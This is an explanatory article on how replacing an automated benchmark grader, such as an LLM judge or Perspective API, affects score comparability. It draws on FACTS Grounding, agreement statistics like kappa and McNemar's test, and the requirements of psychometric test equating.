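# Comparing benchmark scores after the automated grader is replaced

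## Automated graders and why benchmarks replace them

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems. Most benchmarks are too large for people to mark by hand, so a program called a grader marks them. The grader is sometimes a few lines of code that look for the right answer, and often a second AI model. A benchmark may well outlast its grader. Companies withdraw the models behind graders or retrain them without notice, and benchmark maintainers replace old graders with better ones. Scores from before and after the change then appear in the same table, although different graders produced them.

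Testing organisations face a similar problem because their exam questions change from year to year. They have developed methods, called equating, for deciding when two scores are interchangeable and for converting one into the other. Much of this work also applies to a change of grader, but some of it does not, and for some pairs of graders no conversion exists.

### One response, from item to score

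*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes FACTS Parametric, a benchmark of 2,104 short factual questions that tests what an AI model knows without looking anything up. One question is, in full, "triphosgene boiling point (°C)". A single question or task like this is called an item, and the AI model being tested is called the system. This item comes with a reference answer, 206 °C, and a note that any answer from 203 to 206 is acceptable.

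Suppose a system's response to a question is that triphosgene boils at about 205 °C. The grader takes the question, the reference answer and the response, and returns a verdict on that response. In FACTS Parametric, the grader is Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro following a written instruction, and the possible verdicts are correct, incorrect, not attempted and unknown. The benchmark collects three verdicts per response and averages them. A system's score combines its verdicts across the benchmark, here as the percentage correct. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score in the 2025 results, at 76.4%.

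A grader's verdicts can be mistaken. To find out how often, researchers ask people, preferably experts in the subject, to mark a sample of responses, and they treat each human verdict, called the gold label, as correct. An item's reference answer, such as 206 °C, stays the same whatever the system writes, but every new response needs its own gold label, which gets expensive. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, found that a language model with a single clear rubric sometimes matched or beat non-expert human graders, for less than a thousandth of the time and money.

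The grader includes everything used to turn a response into a verdict. If the grader is a language model, that means the exact model version, the instruction, the sampling settings, and the parser (the code that extracts the verdict from the model's reply). Changing any of these can change the score.

### Kinds of grader

The simplest graders match answers. A program looking for the exact string "206" would fail the triphosgene response above, even though that response is acceptable. A slightly better program would extract the number, check it against the permitted range, and pass the response. It might also pass a response that offers 205 °C and 90 °C as alternatives, if it read only the first number. Dev and colleagues describe string matching as brittle because small differences in format or phrasing can make it misgrade a response.

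For code, the grader can run the response. If the item asks for a function that returns the median of a list, a test suite calls the function on lists with known medians and passes the response if every output matches. The suite can miss errors that its cases don't cover. If it contains no lists of even length, for example, it will pass a function that mishandles only those lists.

Some benchmark makers train a classifier on human grades of responses to their benchmark. TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite answers based on popular misconceptions, came with a language model fine-tuned to label answers true or false. The model's host later withdrew it.

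A prompted language model needs no such training. Users write grading instructions for a general-purpose model, an approach called LLM-as-a-judge. FACTS Grounding, a sister benchmark of FACTS Parametric, gives systems a long document and a request, and its graders fail any response containing a claim that the document doesn't support. Other benchmarks use numerical scores, such as the 1 to 10 scale on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn prompts. A grader may have less knowledge than the system it grades, but *Graders Should Cheat* (Zhou, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) shows that a reference solution or item-specific guidelines can make up for much of this gap, enough for weaker models to grade stronger ones.

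The last kind of grader is a hosted scoring service, which accepts a text and returns a number. The best known is Perspective API, which Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has run since 2017. It rates a text's toxicity from 0 to 1, where toxic means roughly rude enough to make people leave a discussion. RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark that tests whether language models produce offensive text, treats anything above 0.5 as toxic. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) counted 61 papers that used the service to evaluate language models.

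How long a grader remains usable depends on who holds it. Researchers can keep a copy of answer-matching code, a test suite or a model with downloadable weights, and run it again next year on the same responses. A model on a company's server is available only as long as the company keeps it there, and the company can change it.

### Why benchmarks change graders

The simplest reason to replace a grader is that the old one stops running. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page says that on August 13, 2025, the company gave notice that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would retire that October, after which requests to it would fail. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was one of the three graders in the first version of FACTS Grounding, so once it retired, nobody could use Anthropic's service to grade a new system with the original panel. Anthropic recommends Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the replacement and advises developers to test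 it on their own tasks first. That is sensible advice for a chatbot, but a benchmark that switches to the recommended model is still using a different grader.

Perspective API is also being shut down. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will run until December 31, 2026, and the company will offer no direct help with migration. Hartmann and colleagues have saved its scores for 5.9 million snippets of text from 77 datasets. These scores are worth having, but they can't be used to grade new text.

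Model retirements now interrupt research on graders. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro as graders, but the cloud platform dropped the older one during the study. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve language models mark school essays and lost access to one, Claude Sonnet 4, between the Portuguese and English halves of the work.

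A grader can also change while its name stays the same, which is harder to notice. In February 2023, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues scored the RealToxicityPrompts texts again with Perspective API, which the dataset's makers had used to score them before September 2020. Running a grader on stored texts that another grader has already scored is called rescoring. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis et al., 2023) reports that after the rescoring, the number of prompts scored as toxic fell by 49%, from about 22,000 to about 11,000. Jigsaw had retrained the model between the two scorings and provided no version numbers that users could pin.

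The problem affected HELM, a public leaderboard whose Stanford maintainers added systems over time and kept each system's original toxicity scores, so its scores came from different versions of the grader. In April 2023, when HELM was about six months old, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored output of all 37 systems. The toxic share changed for 13 systems, and the ranking changed in 24 places. One OpenAI model, text-curie-001, moved from 35th to 23rd.

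Maintainers sometimes choose to replace a grader because a better or cheaper one has appeared. For the second version of FACTS Grounding, Cheng and colleagues kept every prompt from the first version, replaced the three graders (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) with two newer ones (Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5), and slightly reworded the grading instruction. The reason they gave was a closer match with human ratings, not the retirement of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

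Benchmarks may also replace a grader because someone finds a fault in it. In one of Ayyagari's pilot studies, Gemini 2.5 Pro compared pairs of answers in free text, and a parser then looked for its verdict. The parser could not read a verdict in about 24% of the replies, so the model was made to fill in a fixed field instead. This changed the grader even though the underlying model stayed the same.

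### What a changed score can mean

Say that system A scored 70 last year under the old grader and system B scores 76 this year under the new one. Writing $S_{\text{old}}(A)$ for A's score under the old grader, and so on, the difference splits into two parts:

$$S_{\text{new}}(B) - S_{\text{old}}(A) = [S_{\text{new}}(B) - S_{\text{new}}(A)] + [S_{\text{new}}(A) - S_{\text{old}}(A)]$$

The first bracket compares the two systems under one grader, which is the comparison leaderboard readers want. The second compares the two graders on one system's responses. The published scores give only the total, 6 points, which could be 10 from the systems and minus 4 from the graders, or 0 from the systems and 6 from the graders. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) calls this "evaluator-replacement ambiguity". *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026)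 found that newer graders are not reliably harsher, so readers cannot infer the sign of the second bracket from which grader is newer.

Some verdicts change even when the grader stays the same. Ayyagari ran Gemini 2.5 Pro ten times over the same answers, with the version fixed and the sampling temperature at zero, and 4.9% of verdicts still flipped on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 user prompts. Those flips mostly cancelled out in the totals, but differences between graders did not. MT-Bench scores differed by about 2 points out of 10 depending on which model graded the answers. A few flipped verdicts are therefore weak evidence that a hosted grader has changed, while a shift in the average over many responses is worth investigating.

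Replacing a grader creates a different problem from the one that exam equating usually corrects. A testing organisation writes new questions because last year's candidates have seen the old ones. If the new paper is harder, equally able candidates get lower marks, and equating compensates for the difference in difficulty, on the assumption that the marking rules have stayed the same. When a benchmark's grader is replaced, as in the second version of FACTS Grounding, the marking changes while the items stay the same, so the same response can be marked correct by one grader and incorrect by the other. One practical advantage is that a stored response can go through both graders unaltered, provided that the old one still runs, whereas a candidate who sits both papers will be tired or will have learned something from the first.

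### How graders err

Three rates describe a grader that returns right-or-wrong verdicts, and measuring them requires gold labels. Accuracy is the share of the grader's verdicts that match the gold labels, though benchmark papers often use "accuracy" to mean a system's score instead. The false-accept rate is the share of wrong responses that the grader passes, and the false-reject rate is the share of right responses that it fails.

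Cheng and colleagues tested candidate graders for FACTS Grounding on 320 responses that people had already marked. Their published precision and recall figures imply that 252 responses were right (the document supported them) and 68 were wrong. The other rates follow from those counts. The table shows the three old graders with the old instruction and the two new graders with the new one.

| Grader | Version of FACTS Grounding | Accuracy | False-accept rate | False-reject rate | Share of responses passed |
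|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | first | 80.9% | 85% | 1% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | first | 75.9% | 71% | 12% | 85% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | first | 67.8% | 72% | 21% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | second | 75.9% | 51% | 17% | 77% |
| GPT-5 | second | 71.6% | 32% | 27% | 64% |

Accuracy is a poor measure for choosing a grader here. Since 79% of the responses were right, a grader that passed every response would be 79% accurate, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the most accurate of the five, is only slightly better. Cheng and colleagues instead chose the new graders by a measure that gives the rarer wrong responses as much weight as the right ones.

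The last column directly affects scores because FACTS Grounding averages the share of responses that each grader passes, before a further step that fails responses for dodging the request. On these 320 responses, the average is 86% for the old panel and 70% for the new one, compared with 79% for the human raters. Both panels graded the same responses, so the 16-point drop comes from the change of graders, but a reader could mistake it for a difference between two systems. The gap on the leaderboard could be larger or smaller because the systems there produce a different mix of right and wrong responses.

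Severity is a general tendency to score low, and the term comes from research on human examiners. When verdicts are right or wrong, a severe grader passes a low share of responses. This can happen because it catches more of the wrong responses or because it fails more of the right ones, so a severe grader isn't necessarily a bad one. When verdicts are numbers, a severe grader gives a low average. Sunkavalli's twelve models marked the same 977 Portuguese essays on a scale from 0 to 1000, and the harshest and most lenient were 219 points apart. Yet all twelve models' correlations with the human marks fell between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation measures whether two sets of marks rise and fall together, so it stays the same if one examiner takes 200 points off every essay.

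The FACTS results suggest that a grader model's severity can vary from one set of responses to another. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports results from the first version in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses on one set of items scored 87.3% with Gemini 1.5 Pro as grader, 86.7% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself and 71.7% with GPT-4o. GPT-4o was the harshest grader on that set, but it passed more of the 320 test responses than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did.

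## How two equally accurate graders can disagree

Two of the FACTS graders, GPT-4o from the old panel and Gemini 2.5 Flash from the new one, have the same accuracy, 75.9%. But GPT-4o passed 85% of the test responses and Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 77%, so replacing the first with the second would have lowered the score on that set by 8 points.

A grader's accuracy doesn't show which responses it gets wrong or whether its errors are false accepts or false rejects. When one grader replaces another, the number of verdicts that change depends on whether the two err on the same responses, and the size of the change in scores depends on whether their errors are false accepts or false rejects.

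### How many verdicts change

Suppose that two graders give right-or-wrong verdicts on the same responses, with error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$. They agree when both are correct. They also agree when both err, because with only two possible verdicts there is only one way to be mistaken. So they disagree on exactly those responses where one grader errs and the other doesn't. If both err on a share $b$ of the responses, the first grader errs alone on $e_1 - b$ and the second on $e_2 - b$, and the disagreement is

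$$D = (e_1 - b) + (e_2 - b) = e_1 + e_2 - 2b$$

Two graders that are each 90% accurate can still disagree, and how often depends on $b$, the share of responses they both grade incorrectly. If they err on the same responses, $b$ is 10% and they never disagree. If their errors never coincide, $b$ is 0 and they disagree on 20% of responses. If their errors are statistically independent, $b$ is 1% and they disagree on 18%.

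Machine learning researchers call this quantity churn, the share of predictions that change when one classifier replaces another. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) prove that churn can't exceed the sum of the two error rates, and conclude that "one cannot infer churn from test accuracy". They trained the same image classifier five times with different random starting points. Every run was about 92% accurate, yet any two runs disagreed on about 8% of the images. Each image had ten possible labels, so two runs could both be wrong and still disagree. The same can happen when graders have more than two verdicts, as the one for FACTS Parametric does, so they can disagree more often than the formula gives.

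The unknown in the formula, $b$, is well above the independent rate for current language models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two responses in 400 pairs with known answers. The three were 91% to 93% accurate and made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent graders would. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56. For two graders with the same error rate $e$ and an error correlation $\rho$, the formula becomes $D = 2e(1-e)(1-\rho)$, so two such models that each err 8% of the time would disagree on about 6.5% of pairs, compared with 14.7% if their errors were independent. The average correlation between a frontier model's errors and those of a small open-weight model was only 0.07. Replacing an old, weak grader with a frontier model should therefore change far more verdicts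 than replacing one frontier model with another.

On harder material, how often two equally accurate graders disagree can vary widely from pair to pair. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models whether one sentence follows from another, and their error rates fell between 28% and 36%. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, depending on the pair. If both models in a pair err on 32% of items, those correlations mean that exactly one of them errs on 17% to 37% of items.

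Maintainers can also measure $D$ directly, without gold labels, by comparing the graders' verdicts. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed on 22.1% of verdicts, the highest rate for any pair of the three graders, and attributes the disagreement to consistent differences in strictness.

Part of any measured disagreement is the run-to-run noise that Ayyagari found, which in one pilot study was 6% to 8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 3% for Claude Haiku 4.5. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) reworded the safety policy that the graders were applying, without changing its meaning. After they subtracted the noise, up to 9.1% of verdicts had flipped. Rewording the grading instruction, as the second version of FACTS Grounding did, can therefore change verdicts even if the grader model stays the same.

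### How a gain can read as a loss

Changed verdicts have little effect on an average score if they cancel out. They don't cancel out when one grader errs mostly by accepting wrong answers and the other mostly by rejecting correct ones.

Suppose the old grader rejects 4% of correct responses and accepts 16% of wrong ones, while the new grader rejects 16% of correct responses and accepts 4% of wrong ones. On a test set where half the responses are correct, both graders are 90% accurate.

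A system's score is the share of responses that the grader passes. If a share $t$ of the system's responses is truly right, and the grader has false-reject rate $r$ and false-accept rate $a$, then

$$S = t(1-r) + (1-t)a = a + (1-a-r)\,t$$

The old grader gives a score of $0.16 + 0.80t$, and the new one gives $0.04 + 0.80t$. The old grader scores every system 12 points higher, provided its error rates are the same for every system.

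| Share of responses truly right | Score under the old grader | Score under the new grader |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (system A, last year) | 64 | 52 |
| 70% (system B, this year) | 72 | 60 |

The leaderboard shows 64 for system A and 60 for system B, so B appears 4 points worse, although it is actually 10 points better. In the earlier decomposition, the systems contribute +8 points and the graders −12.

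The 10-point improvement raises the score by only 8 points because both graders misgrade some responses. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, point out that the factor $1-a-r$, known as Youden's J, is the share of a true difference that appears in the scores. The graders in this example have the same J, so the gap between their scores stays at 12 points. Real graders often differ in J as well. Collot and colleagues describe two graders for safety violations with J values of 0.61 and 0.49, so a true difference of 10 points between two systems would appear as 6.1 points with the first grader and 4.9 with the second. The second grader had the higher accuracy, 90% against 85%, because violations were rare in the test set and it raised fewer false alarms.

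The direction of a grader's bias can also depend on the system. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect grader overstates the accuracy of systems whose true accuracy is below $a/(a+r)$ and understates it for those above. In the example, this threshold is 80% for the old grader, which therefore overstates most systems, and 20% for the new one, which understates most of them. Lee and colleagues warn that some reported progress may come from such errors rather than from better models. A change of grader can hide real progress in the same way.

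In the example, the graders' equal accuracy depends on the test set. On system B's responses, 70% of which are correct, the old grader is 92.4% accurate and the new one 87.6%.

### The table that a replacement report should print

The most useful record of a change of grader is a two-by-two table of old verdicts against new ones on the same stored responses. The table for the example covers 1,000 responses, half of them correct. It assumes that both graders are wrong on the same 2% of responses, so $D$ is 10% + 10% − 4%, or 16%.

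| | New grader passes | New grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old grader passes** | 420 (410 right, 10 wrong) | 140 (70 right, 70 wrong) | 560 |
| **Old grader fails** | 20 (10 right, 10 wrong) | 420 (10 right, 410 wrong) | 440 |
| **Total** | 440 | 560 | 1,000 |

The totals are the graders' scores on this set, 56 for the old grader and 44 for the new one. The two cells where the graders disagree hold 160 responses, 140 of which only the old grader passes. A single agreement figure would not show that imbalance.

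The counts outside the brackets require no human labels, only one run of the new grader over responses that the old one has already scored. To find out which grader is more accurate, people need to label only the 160 responses where the graders disagree. On the other 840, the graders are both right or both wrong, so labeling those responses wouldn't show which grader is more accurate. In this table, the old grader is correct on 80 of the 160 and the new grader on the other 80, so they are equally accurate. Estimating false-accept and false-reject rates does require labels from all four cells.

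Two graders whose scores differ by 12 points on the same responses must disagree on at least 12% of them. Based on accuracy alone, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 48% of the FACTS test responses. Their false-accept and false-reject rates narrow that range to between 8% and 39%, but finding the actual figure requires the full table.

### What the usual statistics leave out

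Reports on graders seldom include this table. They usually summarise it in one number, and each of the common summaries leaves out information that matters when one grader replaces another.

Percent agreement is $1 - D$, here 84%. It is easy to understand, but it would still be 84% if the 160 disagreements were split evenly between the two directions, and the two scores would then be equal. An early study, *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024), had thirteen graders, most of them language models of that period, mark nine systems' answers to 400 trivia questions. Graders that agreed with people on more than 90% of verdicts could still be more than 10 points away from the human score. That would be impossible on a single set of responses, since each point of difference requires at least 1% of verdicts to differ. Presumably the agreement figures are averages over the nine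 systems, with lower agreement on some.

Cohen's kappa adjusts for the agreement that two graders would reach by chance. With observed agreement $p_o$ and chance agreement $p_c$,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_c}{1 - p_c}$$

Chance agreement comes from the totals in the table. The old grader passes 56% and the new one 44%, so if they gave their verdicts independently, they would agree on 0.56 × 0.44 + 0.44 × 0.56 of the responses, or 49%. Kappa is then 0.68.

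Kappa depends heavily on how many responses pass. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, give an example from veterinary medicine. Two examiners judged the left eyes of 60 dogs and agreed on 53. Nearly all the agreed cases were healthy enough for breeding, and kappa was only 0.18. When Kowalska and colleagues altered the data so that about half the agreed cases were healthy, keeping the same seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77. As systems improve and nearly every response on a benchmark passes, the kappa between two graders can therefore drop even though neither grader has changed.

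Kappa also treats the two graders alike, so it can't show which one is more severe. In Thakur and colleagues' data, Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, was still a better guide than percent agreement. When pi was above 0.8, the grader's scores were within 5 points of the human ones.

A variant of kappa measures how much two graders' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracies alone would predict. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) compute chance agreement from the two accuracies instead of the pass rates. Two independent graders that are each 90% accurate would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 of the responses, or 82%. The graders in the table agree on 84%, which gives a kappa of only 0.11. They agree mostly because each is usually correct, and their mistakes overlap little more than expected by chance. Geirhos and colleagues developed the measure to compare image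 classifiers with people. On two of their three main sets of altered images, the classifiers' errors overlapped strongly with one another but barely more than expected by chance with human errors.

Correlation is the weakest evidence of the four. In the table, the correlation between single verdicts is 0.70. Researchers more often correlate the scores of whole systems, and in the worked example that correlation is exactly 1 despite the constant 12-point gap. Correlation across systems can also be high when single verdicts are poor. One of Thakur and colleagues' graders checked only whether a reference answer appeared somewhere in the response. Its Scott's pi with the human verdicts was 0.64, yet its ranking of the nine systems correlated at 0.99 with the human ranking. Such a grader may be good enough for ordering systems that it has scored itself, but it would be a bad replacement on a leaderboard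 that keeps its old scores.

McNemar's test, unlike the other three, is about direction. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, set out several versions of it, all based on the two disagreement cells. If $n_{10}$ responses pass only under the old grader and $n_{01}$ pass only under the new one, the simplest version is

$$z = \frac{n_{10} - n_{01}}{\sqrt{n_{10} + n_{01}}}$$

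If the graders are equally severe, each disagreement is equally likely to go in either direction, and $z$ should be between about −2 and 2. In the table, $z$ is (140 − 20)/√160, or 9.5, which is very strong evidence that the new grader is more severe. The test can't detect balanced disagreement. If two graders disagreed on 160 responses, with 80 in each direction, $z$ would be zero.

Researchers can also use McNemar's test to compare the graders' accuracy, by counting the responses on which only the old grader matches the gold label and those on which only the new one does. In the table both counts are 80, so $z$ is zero, whereas the earlier version of the test gave 9.5 on the same 1,000 responses. Researchers who report that "McNemar's test found no difference" need to state which version they used.

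Either way, the test assumes that the responses are independent of one another. Twenty systems' responses to the same item are not independent, because a confusing item can cause a grader to misjudge all twenty. Hossain and colleagues measured the effect in a related case, where ten graders voted on the same pairs of responses. Treating every vote as independent produced a significant difference between two systems in up to 28% of comparisons where a test that counted each pair once found none.

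### Why a non-significant difference is weak evidence

Yang and colleagues ran the correctness version of McNemar's test on two series of graders. One series was four sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3, from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters, and the other was four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model. They used four datasets with human labels. In three, the grader picks the better of two responses: LLMBar (419 deliberately tricky pairs), PandaLM (894 pairs) and a sample of user votes from Chatbot Arena (1,997 pairs). The fourth, Judge's Verdict, has 200 answers to technical questions, each labeled on a three-level scale.

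Each of the two series has three upgrades from one model to the next, so testing every upgrade on the three datasets of pairs takes 18 tests. About one of these would come out significant at the 5% level even if no upgrade made any difference. Yang and colleagues therefore applied Holm's correction, which requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/18, the next smallest below 0.05/17, and so on until one fails.

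Two results remained significant after the correction, both comparing the smallest Qwen3 model with the next smallest. The larger model raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46.3% to 61.7% and also made a significant gain on Chatbot Arena. Neighbouring MiniMax releases differed by at most 2.2 points in accuracy, and none of their nine tests was significant even before the correction.

The tests don't show that a benchmark maintainer can safely replace one MiniMax release with the next. They compare accuracy, and the two graders in the table have the same accuracy but produce scores 12 points apart. The tests also don't show how many verdicts changed, which could be a large number if newly correct verdicts offset newly incorrect ones. The verdicts may be unstable, since the MiniMax releases changed 12% to 15% of their LLMBar verdicts when only the order of the two responses was swapped.

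The tests could also have missed real differences in accuracy. If two graders disagree on 16% of LLMBar's 419 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in their accuracy extends almost 4 points either side of the estimate, so the tests would usually miss a true difference of 2 points. Yang and colleagues used the exact version of McNemar's test, which makes a miss more likely. Fagerland and colleagues found that with up to 100 pairs, this version gives a false positive barely 3% of the time when it should allow 5%, which reduces its power. They recommend the mid-p variant. In one of their medical examples, with 6 disagreements on one side and 16 on the other, the exact test gives a p-value of 0.053 and the mid-p test gives 0.035.

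Showing that two graders are close enough takes a different procedure. The maintainer decides in advance on the largest tolerable score difference, say 1 point, and then checks that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. For the two graders in the table, the interval runs from about 9.6 to 14.4 points, which is outside a 1-point margin. A small sample can't pass this check by accident, because its interval is too wide. Even if the graders pass, the new one may rank the responses differently, which Zhang and Yang treat as a separate problem from severity.

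### Consistency statistics and the responses behind them

It is tempting to judge a grader by statistics that don't need gold labels. Exam researchers have long used one called KR-20, the Kuder–Richardson coefficient. It applies when a grader checks each response against a list of $K$ elements, and it is high when responses that satisfy one element tend to satisfy the others:

$$\text{KR-20} = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)}{s^2}\right)$$

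Here $p_j$ is the share of responses that satisfy element $j$, and $s^2$ is the variance of the responses' total scores.

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, tested whether the KR-20 coefficient measures anything about the grader. Zhu constructed 210 short answers to science questions, each with a ten-element checklist, and chose which elements each answer would contain, so the correct verdicts were known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 then graded the answers, and 180 of its replies were usable. KR-20 was 0.522 on the model's verdicts and 0.523 on the correct ones. Treating 0.52 as the model's reliability would therefore mean giving the same mediocre rating to a grader that made no errors.

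KR-20 rises when the responses differ more in quality, whoever grades them, because their total scores spread out and $s^2$ grows. When Zhu simulated a grader with Claude Haiku 4.5's overall error rate of 4.7% and varied only the spread of the responses, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68.

Zhu applies the same objection to *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, by Choi, Park and colleagues (2026). They test graders with slightly altered prompts, which does probe the grader, but they also take a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model lacks the basic capability to judge. They calculate reliability as the variance in estimated quality divided by that variance plus estimation error, so the same model would get a lower figure on responses that were closer together in quality.

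When a grader is replaced, the old and new graders can score the same stored responses, which removes the effect of the spread. Any difference in KR-20 then comes from the graders, but it doesn't show which one is better, because some kinds of error raise KR-20. Claude Haiku 4.5's mistakes clustered within particular questions and responses, and its KR-20 was 0.522. When Zhu scattered mistakes at random at the same false-accept and false-reject rates, KR-20 averaged 0.470, so the clustering had raised it. The close match with the correct verdicts was therefore partly luck, and with only 13 questions left in the usable data, a difference of 0.05 in either direction remains possible.

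The labelled verdicts showed that Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 10.4% of the elements that were absent and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present, so nearly all its mistakes inflated scores. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so a maintainer can see which lines to rewrite.

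## What test equating requires of two graders

Exam makers first produced several versions of the same test to prevent cheating. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025), a chapter of the handbook *Educational Measurement*, traces the practice to the Army Alpha, an intelligence test for American recruits in the First World War. Its makers assigned questions to versions at random, discarded versions that turned out too hard or too easy, and treated scores on the rest as interchangeable. By 1941 the makers of the SAT, the college admissions test, were adjusting scores for differences in difficulty between versions.

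Each version of an exam is called a form. Kolen (2025) points out in *Linking and Equating I CTT Methods* that a higher average on a new form could mean better candidates, easier questions or both. A change of grader creates a similar ambiguity. If equating succeeds, a converted score from one form can replace a score from the other for any purpose.

Moses lists six requirements for equating two forms of a test. The forms must measure the same construct, under the same conditions, with equal and high reliability. The conversion between them must be equitable, the same for every population, and symmetric. When a benchmark replaces its grader, the two forms are the same items scored by the old grader and by the new one.

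### The same construct

A construct is the ability or quality that a test's makers want to measure. Keeping the same items doesn't guarantee that the test still measures the same construct, because the grader determines what counts as a good answer. If a grader for FACTS Grounding passed claims that were true but absent from the provided document, the score would partly reflect the model's general knowledge.

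*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that whether two benchmarks both used a language model as grader predicted similar results better than whether they shared a concept. The finding was almost the same with Qwen3-30B or Llama-3.3-70B as the default grader. However, benchmarks with such graders also tend to ask for free-text answers, which may explain some of the similarity.

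Checking a grader against the construct is difficult if nobody has defined the construct. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (Federiakin, 2025) argues that only a handful of benchmarks define what they measure as clearly as exams in the social sciences do. Maintainers can still compare the two graders with each other. If both measure the same thing, their scores for the same responses should correlate as closely as two runs of one grader do. Dividing the correlation between graders by the correlation between runs corrects for random noise, and a result of 1 means that the graders order the responses identically apart from that noise.

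The variances that Sunkavalli reports for twelve language models marking essays imply an average correlation of about 0.72 between two models and 0.91 between two runs of one model, a ratio of 0.80. The true ratio may be a little higher, because this calculation counts differences in how widely the models spread their marks as disagreement. Even so, the models seem to differ about which essays are better as well as about how harshly to mark them. One possible cause, in Zhang and Yang's account of grader changes, is that a new grader weighs criteria such as soundness and novelty differently.

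### The same conditions of measurement

The conditions of measurement include the instructions, the time allowed and any permitted aids. Moses also lists the scoring procedure. Taken literally, this means that scores cannot be equated when a benchmark replaces its grader. Moses's classification supports this reading, since it places links between tests whose scoring drifts among the weaker kinds, which offer comparable scales at best.

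On a looser reading, the conditions matter only if they affect the scores. Essay exams often have different human markers each year, but testing organisations still link the scores. They have both years' markers grade the same responses, then adjust for the difference in leniency. By the same reasoning, a severe grader is like a hard set of questions. Moses doubts that essay exams can yield interchangeable scores, partly because they have few questions and may cover a subject unevenly. That objection applies less to a benchmark with thousands of unchanged items.

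The literal reading is the safer default, because a harder test form doesn't change the standard for judging answers, whereas a new grader may. Maintainers who want to call their scores equated should therefore have to show that the other five requirements hold. If the only change is a new parser that alters one verdict in ten thousand, the choice of reading makes little difference.

Maintainers can at least avoid changing several conditions together. The second version of FACTS Grounding changed the grader models, their number and the wording of the instruction, so the 16-point drop on the test responses can't be attributed to any one of them. Wording alone can affect how graders compare in severity. Sunkavalli had the models mark essays again with a paraphrased rubric and compared the two rankings of models by severity. Agreement between the rankings, where 1 means an identical order, was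 0.89 for the Portuguese essays but only 0.56 for the English ones.

### Equal and high reliability

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences rather than chance. *Linking and Equating II IRT Methods* (2025), a teaching module from the National Council on Measurement in Education, says that scores are interchangeable only if the test forms are equally reliable. A critical note, *Invariant Thinking vs. Invariant Measurement*, calls equal reliability more of a convenience than a requirement.

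Suppose a company deploys only systems that score at least 80, and one system averages 82 under both graders. If its score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 1 point under the old grader, it misses the threshold about 2% of the time. If the standard deviation is 4 points under the new grader, it misses about 31% of the time. The system's developer would prefer the old grader, even though the average scores are equal. The developer of a system that averages 78 would prefer the new grader, because more variable scores give that system a better chance of reaching 80.

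Maintainers can check reliability by running both graders several times over the same stored responses. Federiakin considers reliability a minor concern for benchmarks because random error shrinks as the number of items grows. That is reasonable for a total over thousands of items, but less so for MT-Bench's 80 prompts or for a score on one category. Choi and colleagues found that a grader's reliability varied by criterion, so maintainers who report separate scores for criteria such as coherence and naturalness need to check each one.

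High reliability doesn't make a grader accurate. In Sunkavalli's study, nine of the twelve models reached a reliability of 0.80 with one run per essay and the other three needed two, yet most gave marks well below those of human graders. More runs would make the marks more precise, but they would still be too low.

### Equity, and Lord's argument that equating is impossible

Equity means that nobody has a reason to prefer one form to the other. The psychometrician Frederic Lord's strict 1980 definition requires that, among candidates of any given ability, converted scores from one form have the same distribution as scores from the other. On a leaderboard, developers of both strong and weak systems should have no reason to prefer either grader, but the 80-point threshold violates this condition.

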